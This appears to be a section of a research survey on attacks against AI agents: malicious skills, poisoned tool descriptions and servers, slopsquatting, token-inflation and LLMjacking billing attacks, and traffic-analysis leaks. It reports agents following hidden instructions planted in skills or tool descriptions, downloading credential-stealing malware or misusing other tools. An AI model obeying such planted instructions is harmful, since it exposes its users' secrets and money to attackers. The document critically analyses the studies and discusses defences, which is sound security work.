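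These scanners rarely agreed. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one of the three scanners, and just 468, or 0.69% of the collection, were flagged by all three. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills called malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged 14. SkillSpector had flagged three quarters of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub called suspicious, and VirusTotal had flagged fewer. A skill was much more likely to be called malicious if antivirus engines recognised something in its files, and merely suspicious if the concern was about its instructions. This doesn't show which scanner was right, because the model used the scanners' results to reach its verdict.

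In October, VirusTotal reported that 62% of the 6,637 skills it judged malicious contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in ordinary language. A marketplace that relies on recognising bad files for its strongest verdict could easily put many such skills in the milder category. This may be one reason ClawHub's share is so much lower than VirusTotal's.

The way VirusTotal gets its skills is probably a bigger reason. It analysed skills that people or organisations had submitted, and it doesn't explain who submitted them or why. People are more likely to submit a skill that worries them, so 18.5% can't be used as the share of malicious skills on offer in October.

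These percentages don't measure the risk a particular company runs when it installs a skill, because users don't pick at random from a list of 900,000. Someone looking for a cryptocurrency trading bot on ClawHub in the last week of January probably faced a risk far above 1.9%, while someone installing their software supplier's own skill probably faces a risk below 0.33%.

### A family of skills with 1.7 million installs

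Choosing popular skills may lower the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned the 100 most-used skills on another registry, skills.sh, and their scanners found no critical problems. They thought this was consistent with popularity and community curation filtering out bad skills, but warned that download counts can be inflated and that several malicious skills had been downloaded many times before anyone removed them.

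By the summer, some popular skills on the same registry were malicious. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a very similar name. The setup instructions in the copies led the agent to download a program that searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. The registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million combined installs for the copies by early August, when its owner removed them.

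The headline figure of 1.7 million downloads in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* counts installs, and both Zenity and the article acknowledge that it is not the number of victims, as the headline might suggest. The total adds up several skills that referred to one another, so a user who installed six of them would count at least six times. The count also began on 5 July, when the skills were harmless copies of the originals, and the harmful setup instructions were only added on 11 July.

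Even an install after that date didn't necessarily lead to a theft, because the harmful command was in a separate document that the agent was told to open only when it had to install or start Paperclip. An agent that never had to do this could have used the skill without running the malware. Zenity therefore recommends treating a computer as compromised if the malware ran, and as exposed and in need of checking if someone only installed or used a skill. The malware did collect credentials when Zenity ran the skills in a test environment, but Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack worked on.

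The install count is better evidence about the marketplace. On 11 July, the day they turned malicious, the skills were eighth on the registry's list of trending skills, and the registry showed 46,600 installs for six of them. They stayed up for another three weeks. The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. People have been checking PyPI for malware for many years, and it seems nobody was yet watching skills as closely.

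Another campaign was still active in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security found fake copies of well-known coding skills in 487 public code repositories. This count should be read with caution because 413 were forks, meaning copies that other users had made of an existing repository. Twenty belonged to real developers, and the attackers had used a stolen access token to add the malware. One of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh, where it had passed three independent security audits.

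### Tool servers

A tool server is a program, and a malicious one can do harm without misleading the model. The best-known case is postmark-mcp, which the security firm Koi reported in September 2025. Companies use Postmark to send automated email, such as receipts and password resets. Someone unconnected with Postmark copied the code of its official tool server and published the copy on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Early versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address that the publisher of the copy controlled.

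The agent called the email tool because its user wanted to send an email, and the email went out. The server added the extra recipient after receiving the call, without a jailbreak or injection, so the runtime's record of the call would have looked normal.

Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, based on roughly 1,500 weekly downloads and a guess that a fifth of them represented organisations using the server. The case shows that somebody released a malicious tool server and that people downloaded it, but not how many emails the server's author received.

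A server can also mislead the agent through its tool descriptions. The runtime gets these from the server and puts them into the context, so the author of the wholesaler's order-database server has written part of the model's input before the employee asks for anything.

Legitimate tool descriptions often contain instructions that the model needs to follow to use the tools properly, such as looking up a customer number before searching for an order. A malicious description can include instructions that change how the agent uses another tool, such as one that reads files or makes payments. Researchers call this tool poisoning. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool for the attack to work, because the tool's description is already in the context.

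MCPTox, a benchmark by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), measures how often this works. It tests 20 models on 1,312 cases with poisoned tool descriptions, based on 45 real tool servers with a total of 353 tools. The attack succeeded most often on OpenAI's o1-mini, in 72.8% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to these models being better at following instructions.

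The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. An attack could also fail without a refusal, because a model might ignore the description or fail to carry out the instruction properly. The low refusal rates suggest that when these models avoided harm, they rarely did so by recognising an attack and declining.

Wang and colleagues added the poisoned descriptions themselves, so the benchmark measures what happens after someone connects a malicious server, not how common such servers are. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could be more likely to reject malicious instructions in tool descriptions or could follow them even more reliably.

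### Packages that don't exist

Coding agents constantly install software packages that other people have published. Sometimes an agent tries to install one that doesn't exist, because the model generated a plausible but incorrect name. Normally the registry returns an error and the agent tries something else. But anyone can register an unused name, and if someone has registered that one, the agent installs whatever they uploaded. Many packages can run code during installation, so the attack may work even if the agent never uses the package. This attack is called slopsquatting.

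An attacker gains nothing by registering a name that no model will produce again, so the attacker needs models to invent the same name repeatedly. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested this in *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and checked whether the packages in them existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% from open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

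The researchers then reran 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Because some invented names recur consistently, an attacker could find out which ones are worth registering by prompting the models.

These rates don't apply directly to today's agents, because the models in the study were older and wrote code without trying to install anything. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package can correct itself when it sees the registry's error. Once somebody registers the name, the agent no longer gets that error, which was its easiest way to notice the mistake.

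Some evidence about that last step comes from the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who reported in 2024 that he had registered an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. As with skills, the count doesn't show how many people downloaded it, or how many of them got the name from a model.

In an August 2026 test, researchers looked at 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. Many of these sites publish a text file that explains their content to AI agents. On 120 of the sites, or 1.9%, this file mentioned at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered.

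The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that did nothing except report each installation. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes.

Here the agents installed packages named in a company's own documentation, rather than inventing the names. A model that helped write the documentation may have invented some of them, but others probably came from typing errors or from packages since renamed or abandoned. Looking things up therefore doesn't fully protect an agent from nonexistent packages, because the page it consults may name them too.

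The tests with Lanyado's package and the August ones show that company systems will install a package whose name was registered only shortly before. All of these packages were harmless, so the tests aren't evidence that criminals use the method.

### Checking extensions and limiting their access

Reading a skill before installing it is a useful check. VirusTotal found that in most of the 6,637 malicious skills in its October analysis, a person who opened the files could see the harmful instruction or code. At least 90 of them, or 1.4%, hid it from a human reader. A visible instruction can still look like routine setup, and the reader has to open every file. In the Paperclip copies, the main documents described legitimate tasks and only the setup guide contained the command.

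VirusTotal recommends reading the raw files rather than the formatted version on a website, because the agent gets the raw text. For the same reason, the wholesaler's employee who installs a tool server should read the full tool descriptions and not just the names.

A review covers only what the reviewer saw, and an extension can change afterwards through an update or through material it loads from elsewhere. ESET advises users to stay on a fixed version and monitor changes, but a firm that never updates misses security fixes.

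Automated scanning is useful, if only because few people will read every file. But a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe, because ClawHub's scanners have disagreed with each other and three audits passed a malicious skill in November. ESET also found skills advertised as security scanners that did little more than match known patterns. An agent may report their results very confidently, making a wrong answer look more trustworthy than it is.

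Limiting what an agent can reach can reduce the damage from an attack even if nobody recognises it. The malware in the Paperclip copies looked for credentials in well over 100 places on a computer. If the agent runs in an isolated environment without those credentials, the same malware finds little to steal. Operators can also restrict coding agents to a list of approved packages, so that an agent can't install a newly registered package even if the model suggests it or the documentation mentions it. Somebody has to maintain the list, though, and developers will have to wait when they need a package that isn't on it.

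Such limits help less when the extension needs the sensitive data to do its job. A server that sends the firm's email has to receive it, so reducing postmark-mcp's permissions would not have kept the email from the package's author. To prevent this, the user would have had to notice that the package didn't come from Postmark.

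## Making the victim pay for computation

A tool server can make an agent's owner pay for extra tokens by returning far more text than the task needs. This is a denial-of-wallet attack, which makes the victim pay for unwanted computation. The name comes from earlier research on cloud services that charge by use, where an attacker could cheaply trigger work that the customer had to pay for.

An attacker can also steal the key a firm's agent uses to access its model, or use a model server the firm has left open to the internet. The firm then pays for somebody else's computation. Criminals have been doing this since at least 2024, and in 2026 it cost some organisations up to $1 million. By contrast, nearly all the evidence on inflated tool results comes from laboratories.

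### Why an agent pays again for old results

The runtime resends the whole context at every step, so the agent's owner pays for each old tool result again on every later call. Some providers store the conversation themselves, but they can still charge for the old results each time the model processes them.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If an agent calls its model N times, starting with a prompt of P tokens and adding a tool result of T tokens after each call, then

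total input = N·P + (N(N−1)/2)·T.

The model reads the starting prompt N times, which gives the first term. The second call also includes one tool result, the third includes two, and the last includes N−1, for a total of N(N−1)/2 results. The formula leaves out the model's own output and applies only if the runtime keeps every result in full.

Suppose the starting prompt has 2,000 tokens, each result has 5,000, and the agent makes 20 calls. The total is

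20 × 2,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 990,000 tokens,

or 495 times the input of the first call. The first result alone accounts for 95,000 tokens, because the agent pays for it 19 times. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, the session costs $2.97 and its first call costs 0.6 cents.

An agent that reads 19 long documents to answer a question could easily produce these numbers without being attacked, and its owner might think $2.97 a fair price. An attacker who controls the results can make them longer or give the agent a reason to make more calls. Doubling the size of each result roughly doubles the total, to 1.94 million tokens, while doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples it, to 3.98 million.

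### How much inflated results cost

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only what a tool returns. The operator has already connected the tool, and the agent calls it for a legitimate task. The attacker might have compromised a server the operator trusted, or the operator might have trusted the wrong server from the start, as with postmark-mcp.

A small test isolates the mechanism. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 a task that involved fetching three pages of a document and added about 400 tokens of padding to each page. The next three calls had 404, 812 and 1,214 more input tokens than in an ordinary session. When the researchers padded only the first page, all three later calls still had about 400 extra tokens. The agent completed the task every time. The increase was modest, since the fourth call of the ordinary session already had 4,836 input tokens.

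The main experiment had 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B. Here the results returned to the agent also encouraged it to continue, for instance by suggesting that there was more to find. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call.

The figure of 14,293 is the ratio of a session's tokens to those in its own first call, not to those in a normal session, so it would be a mistake to multiply the wholesaler's usual bill by it. A ratio this large requires a very short first call. If the first call had 100 tokens, the whole session would have about 1.4 million. If it had 5,000, as the wholesaler's agent's does, the same ratio would mean about 71 million.

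Dollar costs are more informative. Zhang and colleagues had prices for 69 attacked sessions and nine ordinary ones. The median attacked session cost $0.72 and the most expensive cost $3.40, while no ordinary session cost more than $0.025. The attack could make a session over 100 times more expensive, though the comparison is rough because the ordinary sessions had a different task. The prices leave out any discounts for repeated input.

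Most of this increase came from keeping the agent busy for longer. In a separate test where attacked and ordinary sessions both lasted four turns, the costliest attack raised the bill by only 31%, and another made no difference or even lowered it. Models also differed in how soon they stopped, so an operator can't count on the model to give up early. On Llama 3.3 70B, the most direct attack always ended within two turns, with an average ratio of 22.6, while a less obvious one averaged 385.7.

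Zhang and colleagues show what happens once an attacker controls a tool's results, but they don't estimate how common the attack is or discuss why anyone would carry it out.

### Four studies that count different things

Three other studies from 2026 report large increases, but they measure different things. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, counted the tokens the model wrote. They altered tool servers so that an agent had to complete a long, pointless procedure before it received the real result. With Mistral Large on one set of tasks, the average output per query rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest increase for any model and task set was a factor of 65.

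The agent usually still gave the user a correct answer. With Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the attack worked and the agent completed the task in 96.2% of queries on one task set, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. In the worst case, the figure was 76.3%, compared with 95.4% normally. Someone who checks only the final answer would therefore often miss the attack. But an organisation that runs its own models would notice it, because other work on the same hardware slowed by about half.

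Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent with prepared tool results. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar attack in a complete installation of OpenClaw, delivered through a malicious skill. Input tokens rose by between 2.7 and 16.4 times on three models, compared with an ordinary request. (Zhang and colleagues quote 6 to 7 times for this attack, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

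Output grew far less than in the simulation. The largest increase was 15.6 times, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a run that failed to return the expected result. OpenClaw lets its model run code, and the models often wrote a short script to produce the required text instead of generating it token by token. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, total output never exceeded 1,273 tokens. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but 658 times is probably far too high an estimate for an agent that can write scripts.

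Dong, Lu and colleagues estimate that the strongest attack raised the cost of a request from $0.019 to $0.286 on Gemini and from $0.187 to $1.01 on Claude. These figures are upper limits because between 91% and 98% of the added input was text the provider had already processed and stored, which it may charge for at a lower rate.

The victim in *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) is instead a software company that charges its customers a flat fee and pays for the agent's computation itself. The attacker is a customer who submits a tool for the agent to use, then makes a request that gives the agent a reason to call it repeatedly. The tool truthfully reports that a background process hasn't finished, so the agent keeps checking. In one test, the same tool and request led to 40 calls while the process was still running and 5 when it had finished.

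Yu and colleagues counted calls, not tokens or dollars. The largest increase was 94 times, from 29 calls to about 2,720. Across five sets of business tasks and four models, the geometric mean increase was 10.3 times. Some of the ratios depend mainly on when the researchers stopped the agent. On one set of tasks, three of the four models went from 5 or 6 calls to about 200, the limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a higher ratio. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, stopped by itself after 26 calls. In a smaller comparison that did count tokens, the median increase was 8.7 times.

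| Study | What the attacker controls | What it counts | Largest increase | Absolute size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Results of a tool already in use | Session input relative to first call | 14,293× | At most $3.40 a session |
| Zhou and colleagues | A tool server | Output tokens per query | 658× | 87 to 57,255 tokens |
| Dong, Lu and colleagues | A skill | Input tokens per request | 16.4× | 13,337 to 218,697 tokens |
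| Yu and colleagues | A customer's request and a tool | Calls per task | 94× | 29 to about 2,720 requests |

The ranking in the fourth column is almost useless for judging which attack is worst. Zhang and colleagues' ratio would be large for any long session, while Dong, Lu and colleagues compare an attacked request with an ordinary one that already had at least 13,000 input tokens. In the studies that give prices, the worst sessions cost between a few cents and a few dollars.

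### Spending caps and compressed histories

Content filters don't help much against these attacks. When Zhou and colleagues had safety models review whole sessions, the models flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked sessions. The text isn't harmful in the usual sense, and a slow verification procedure looks like many that real services use.

The obvious remedy is a spending cap, which stops the agent once a task reaches a set cost. This works whatever the attacker's method, but an attacker can still use up the budget. Zhou and colleagues found that limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the maximum cost, but the attack usually still succeeded within them. If the cap stops the agent, the wholesaler avoids a large bill, but nobody has checked the invoice.

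A spending cap also stops some legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 ordinary tasks with a fixed limit of $0.10 each, and it completed 13. It completed 22 when the limit could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 after the runtime had verified progress. The researchers point out that this result doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the second limit was also higher. The order of the runs and the share of input billed at a discount differed too.

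The fixed cap interrupted nine tasks, all of which had already passed nine of their ten milestones, so the agent had spent almost the full cost of each task without finishing it. In the earlier experiment, no ordinary session cost more than $0.025, so a limit of $0.10 would have seemed generous. An operator needs to base the cap on the most expensive legitimate tasks the agent does, and revise it when the work changes.

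A limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls was worse, interrupting all 60 of the long workflows that Zhang and colleagues tried, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. When they applied the limit only to sessions whose context was growing unusually fast, it interrupted none of the workflows, although the $0.10 cap still stopped seven.

Watching for fast growth seems a good way to catch the cruder attacks early. The researchers' rule for this raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. Together with limits on tokens, steps and spending, it stopped all 41 of the recorded attacks they tested it on. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven cases to test each limit, most of them designed to avoid the growth rule. The other limits stopped these, at a cost of at most $0.105.

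Another approach is to shorten old results before sending them to the model again. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping old results in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries of the facts, which the runtime produced by fixed rules without calling a model. With two providers, keeping the full results cost 21 to 30% more than using summaries. On tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other when it had the summaries, but only 2 of 12 with each when the runtime deleted the results.

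Compression is therefore much better than deletion, but it lowered the bill by only about a fifth. It doesn't stop a malicious tool from prompting more calls, so it can't replace a cap. Fixed rules may also work less well on web pages and emails than on these test tasks, since the runtime has to identify which facts to keep.

To find out how often developers build in such limits, Zhang and colleagues read all the code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for tool servers and the software that connects them. Only 17 had any of the safeguards they were looking for, and only one limited cost. The researchers argue that the limits belong in the runtime, which the audit didn't cover, so the results don't show what share of agents are unprotected. The maintainers of the official MCP toolkit for Python agreed that the limits belong there and closed the researchers' report, saying that the application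 has to decide what goes back into the model's context.

### Stolen keys and open servers

A cap in the runtime doesn't limit an attacker who bypasses the runtime. The wholesaler's agent identifies itself to the model provider with an API key, and the provider bills the wholesaler for every request made with that key. A thief who copies the key can send requests from anywhere. The agent keeps behaving normally, and its records don't show the theft.

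Security companies call this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. According to the security company Sysdig, the first documented cases date from mid-2024. The attackers had stolen credentials for cloud accounts and checked which models those credentials let them use.

Attackers get in using API keys, cloud logins, GitHub access tokens and active sessions, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Once in, they look for more credentials. Some of the malicious skills on ClawHub also collected API keys, so a firm that installs one may later receive a bill for someone else's model use.

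An attacker doesn't need a key to use an open server. Many people run models on their own computers with a program called Ollama, and some make the server reachable from the internet without a password. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools* cites research by SentinelOne and Censys that found 175,000 such servers in 130 countries. That figure counts the servers an attacker could reach, whether or not anyone has abused them. The owner of an abused server loses capacity and pays for the electricity or the cloud rental, but may never see a charge for tokens.

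### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The best early evidence of an organised trade comes from Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Its researchers set up decoy servers that looked like carelessly configured AI services and recorded who tried to use them. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

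The figures are slightly inconsistent. At 972 a day, 35,000 sessions would take 36 days, but Cohen and Fogel give the period as 40 days in a longer version of the report, which makes 875 a day. The decoys may have been offline for a few days, or somebody may have rounded a number. Either way, strangers were trying the servers hundreds of times a day.

Not all of these sessions belonged to the operation in the title. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for tool servers, apparently as a way into company networks. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between the two. The servers that received these sessions were decoys, so the session count also can't show how many real servers the attackers used.

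The operation began with automated scanners that searched the internet for open AI services. Within about two to eight hours of a public scan, other machines tested the services to see which models they offered and how well they responded. A marketplace then sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

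Pillar has an interest in making the threat look large, and its report ends by describing its products. But the marketplace is stronger evidence than the session count. Somebody had set up prices, advertising and a choice of payment methods, which suggests that people were buying.

### Reports from later in 2026

Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, draws on several cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled during the year in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off the access. According to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026), the victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

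These are the worst cases among organisations that called in professional investigators, so they aren't typical losses. Mandiant also sells its services to such victims. But these charges appeared on real accounts, unlike the sessions on Pillar's decoys.

Mandiant's findings also support Pillar's account, in which some criminals break in and others resell the access. Muncaster reports that Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers" because they combine access from many sources and pass customers' requests through it. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. According to *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), Google thinks its access comes from stolen keys. Jet Night's customers may not realise that someone else is paying for their use.

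Other criminals use the access themselves. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October report by the security company Bitsight that stolen keys were powering an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums. VPNCentral describes a similar case in which an attacker ran hacking software on someone else's open model server. The victim's computation is then used to attack other people, which could be a bigger problem than the bill.

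### What the attacker gains

A thief with a stolen key can sell access to the model. At the discounts Cohen and Fogel found, $100,000 worth of model use would bring in $40,000 to $60,000 if the thief could sell all of it. An attacker who inflates a tool result gets neither the money nor the computation, because the victim pays the model provider and the model uses the computation to read padding.

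Theft can also do far more damage than inflated results. A reseller with a stolen key can serve many customers at once, day and night, whereas inflated results affect only the tasks for which the victim's agent uses the tool that returns them. An agent that did 50 such tasks a day, each as expensive as the worst session in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, would cost its owner $170 a day. Reaching $100,000 would take more than 29,000 of those sessions.

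Anyone who controls a tool server that other people trust can do more profitable things with it than inflate their bills. The publisher of postmark-mcp, for example, used it to copy customers' email. Inflating bills would mainly appeal to someone who wants to hurt the victim, such as a competitor or a dissatisfied customer.

Zhang and colleagues mention LeechHijack, an experimental attack in which a tool's results get the victim's agent to do extra work for the attacker. This would give the attacker free computation without a stolen API key. A tool provider that charges per call could also profit from an agent that calls its tool too often, and it might be hard to tell whether the provider planned this or wrote a bad tool.

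Thefts may be recorded more often than inflated results partly because victims are more likely to notice them. A company will investigate an unexpected charge of $100,000, but a task that costs $3 instead of 3 cents looks like an agent that got stuck. Inflated results could therefore be somewhat more common than the lack of reported cases suggests, but they are unlikely to be causing losses on the scale of the thefts, because somebody would have noticed the bills.

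### Limits on the key

Protection against theft has to apply to the account or the server. Cohen and Fogel recommend requiring a login on every model server. This would stop attackers who only look for open servers, but not a thief who has stolen a valid key. David advises treating keys like credit cards.

A spending limit is useful if the provider enforces it, because it then covers every request made with the key, whoever sends it. Like a cap on a single task, though, it can also stop legitimate work. If the wholesaler sets a limit of $20 a day and a thief uses it up by nine in the morning, the firm loses only $20, but its own agent can't check any more invoices until somebody replaces the key. If each agent has a separate key with its own limit, the other agents can keep running.

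## Learning what an agent does from encrypted traffic

Someone who can watch an agent's internet connection may learn what the agent is doing from the size, timing and direction of its packets. Connections to model providers use TLS encryption, which hides the contents of requests and answers but not these properties. The watcher doesn't need a stolen key, a malicious tool or any contact with the agent.

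### What encryption leaves visible

TLS adds a small, fixed number of bytes to a message and otherwise preserves its length. The length of a complete answer reveals little, but most providers stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An answer of 300 tokens may cross the network in 300 pieces, whose sizes depend on the lengths of the words. Similar questions tend to get similar answers, which produce similar sequences of piece sizes and pauses between pieces.

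Tools add their own patterns to the traffic, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded several in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. When an agent generated an image, a text description came first, then a wait, then a large burst of data. A web search produced one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary, while a conversation without tools produced a fairly even flow.

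Anyone on the path between the user and the provider can record these patterns, including the user's internet provider, whoever runs the office or hotel network, a state with access to either, and sometimes a stranger on the same Wi-Fi. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destinations from these observers, but its operator can see them.

### Picking out one topic

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could identify conversations on one sensitive topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic, then tested them on wordings of the money-laundering question that weren't used in training.

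The score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%. The paper's text gives this threshold as 98%, which doesn't match its own results. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova Lite was lowest at 71.2%. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing did.

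The 100 questions are nearly the same question, so the answers were probably more alike than real conversations about money laundering would be. The scores show that an eavesdropper can recognise a question they have prepared for, but recognising a broad subject such as political dissent is likely to be harder. However, McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions and expect longer conversations to reveal more. In a larger test on one model, the scores also kept rising as the classifiers got more training data.

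### When the topic is rare

Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. On a real network almost none would be, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the precision for a case with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the topic. The calculation is

precision = recall / (recall + false-alarm rate × ordinary conversations per target conversation).

For OpenAI's o1-mini, the classifier's projected precision is 10.5% when it finds half of the target conversations, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,340. If an internet provider recorded a million ordinary conversations and 100 about money laundering, the classifier would flag 50 of the 100 and about 427 of the million, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong.

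An observer couldn't fairly accuse anyone based on such a flag alone. But the classifier has cut a million conversations down to 477, a useful shortlist for a police force that can investigate further. The result also depends heavily on whom the observer is watching. The table uses the same recall and false-alarm rate throughout.

| Ordinary conversations per target conversation | Share of flags that are right |
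| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 53.9% |
| 100 | 92.1% |
| 10 | 99.2% |

A flag on a random customer is therefore weak evidence, while a flag on someone who often discusses the topic is strong evidence.

The paper's best-known result is that, for 17 models, an observer could flag target conversations with 100% precision when ordinary conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to 1, while finding only 5 to 20% of the targets. The test can't have been large enough to establish that level of precision. The 10.5% precision for o1-mini is what a single false alarm would produce if the test contained a fifth of the Quora questions, or about 2,340. The 100% figures then presumably mean that there were no false alarms in a test of that size, which would still be statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 780. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce about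 1,280 false alarms, against at most 20 correct flags. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively.

### Which agent, and whose

AgentPrint, a system built by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, tries to identify which agent somebody is using, such as one of the customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI calls GPTs. The choice of agent can itself reveal something about the user, since a person who regularly consults a diagnosis agent may well be a doctor or ill.

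AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.866 when identifying agents from a set of 50. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic also included agents outside the 50. AgentPrint scored higher, at 0.924, when distinguishing five kinds of activity.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then used the set of agents a person consults to guess which of 12 broad occupational groups they belong to. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to LLMs, and for 58.9% across all occupations. The figure for 49 real participants was 69.1%. Three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time if the groups were equally likely, so the method does reveal some information about occupation. However, an observer who knows somebody's internet account will often have easier ways to find out their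 job.

The identification scores probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers wrote prompts that made each agent use its main function, because an email-writing agent asked a casual health question just chats, and its traffic then looks like any other chat. They also assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and that no other online activity interferes. The set of 50 agents is also small, given that there were 755,297 GPTs in an October 2024 count.

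### Why tools may reveal more than chat

The tools of a hosted agent run on the provider's servers, so an eavesdropper sees only how they affect the timing of messages between the user and the provider. An agent on the user's computer contacts other services directly. If the wholesaler's agent ran in the office, the internet provider could see it connect to the model, then to the mail host, then to the bank.

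Research agents are an extreme case. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that such an agent visits 70 to 140 different domains for one query. A question about reproductive health might send it to clinics, support forums and medical sites within a short time. The researchers used only the domains and the timing of the visits to recover over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity. People often run agents locally to protect their privacy, but doing so can make this kind of leak worse.

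The attack assumes the observer can see the domain names. Encrypted name lookups can hide some of them, but the attack still worked when the researchers hid 40% of the trace. A VPN or the anonymity network Tor would hide the whole sequence from the internet provider.

A newer dataset suggests that tool traffic isn't always the most revealing part. For *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks and tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis. In one example, the coding agent Claude Code hands a web search to its model provider, so an outsider sees only traffic to that provider. When it fetches a page itself, the outsider also sees a name lookup and a download from the site. But when the researchers retrained eight methods on the model traffic alone, average accuracy at recognising the kind of task was 5.6 percentage points higher than with all the traffic.

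Li and colleagues masked the network addresses, though, so the methods couldn't use the names of the sites an agent visited. Tools probably add most to the leak when the observer can see those names.

### Laboratory traffic and real traffic

ANT also reports more modest accuracy. The best method identified which of five kinds of work an agent was doing in 72.7% of runs, compared with about a third for always guessing the most common kind. For individual steps, such as searching or writing code, the best accuracy was 46.2% over 47 groups.

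Accuracy was a poor measure of how well the 13 methods detected agents doing malicious work. All of them scored over 90%, but the test had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4%. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious runs.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores. Its dataset, published in September 2026, contains 60,000 interactions between a user and one of ten models, and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. According to the abstract, an observer could infer the model with 97.7% accuracy, the type of prompt (such as coding or summarising) with 76.7%, and the agents' joint task with up to 90.7%.

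The body of the paper gives lower accuracies of 95.7%, 67.4% and about 86%, and a total of 3,970 multi-agent runs instead of 2,838. The lower accuracies are safer to quote because the paper explains how the researchers obtained them. They are still far above chance, which is 10% for the model and the task and 17% for the type of prompt.

The researchers ran small open models on their own server, although the paper's full title includes the word "cloud". They captured the multi-agent traffic inside that machine, so it never crossed the internet or mixed with other users' traffic. The classifier also only had to choose from a set of answers fixed in advance. In one of the paper's tests, its accuracy on the task fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on agents that coordinated in one way and tested on agents that coordinated in another.

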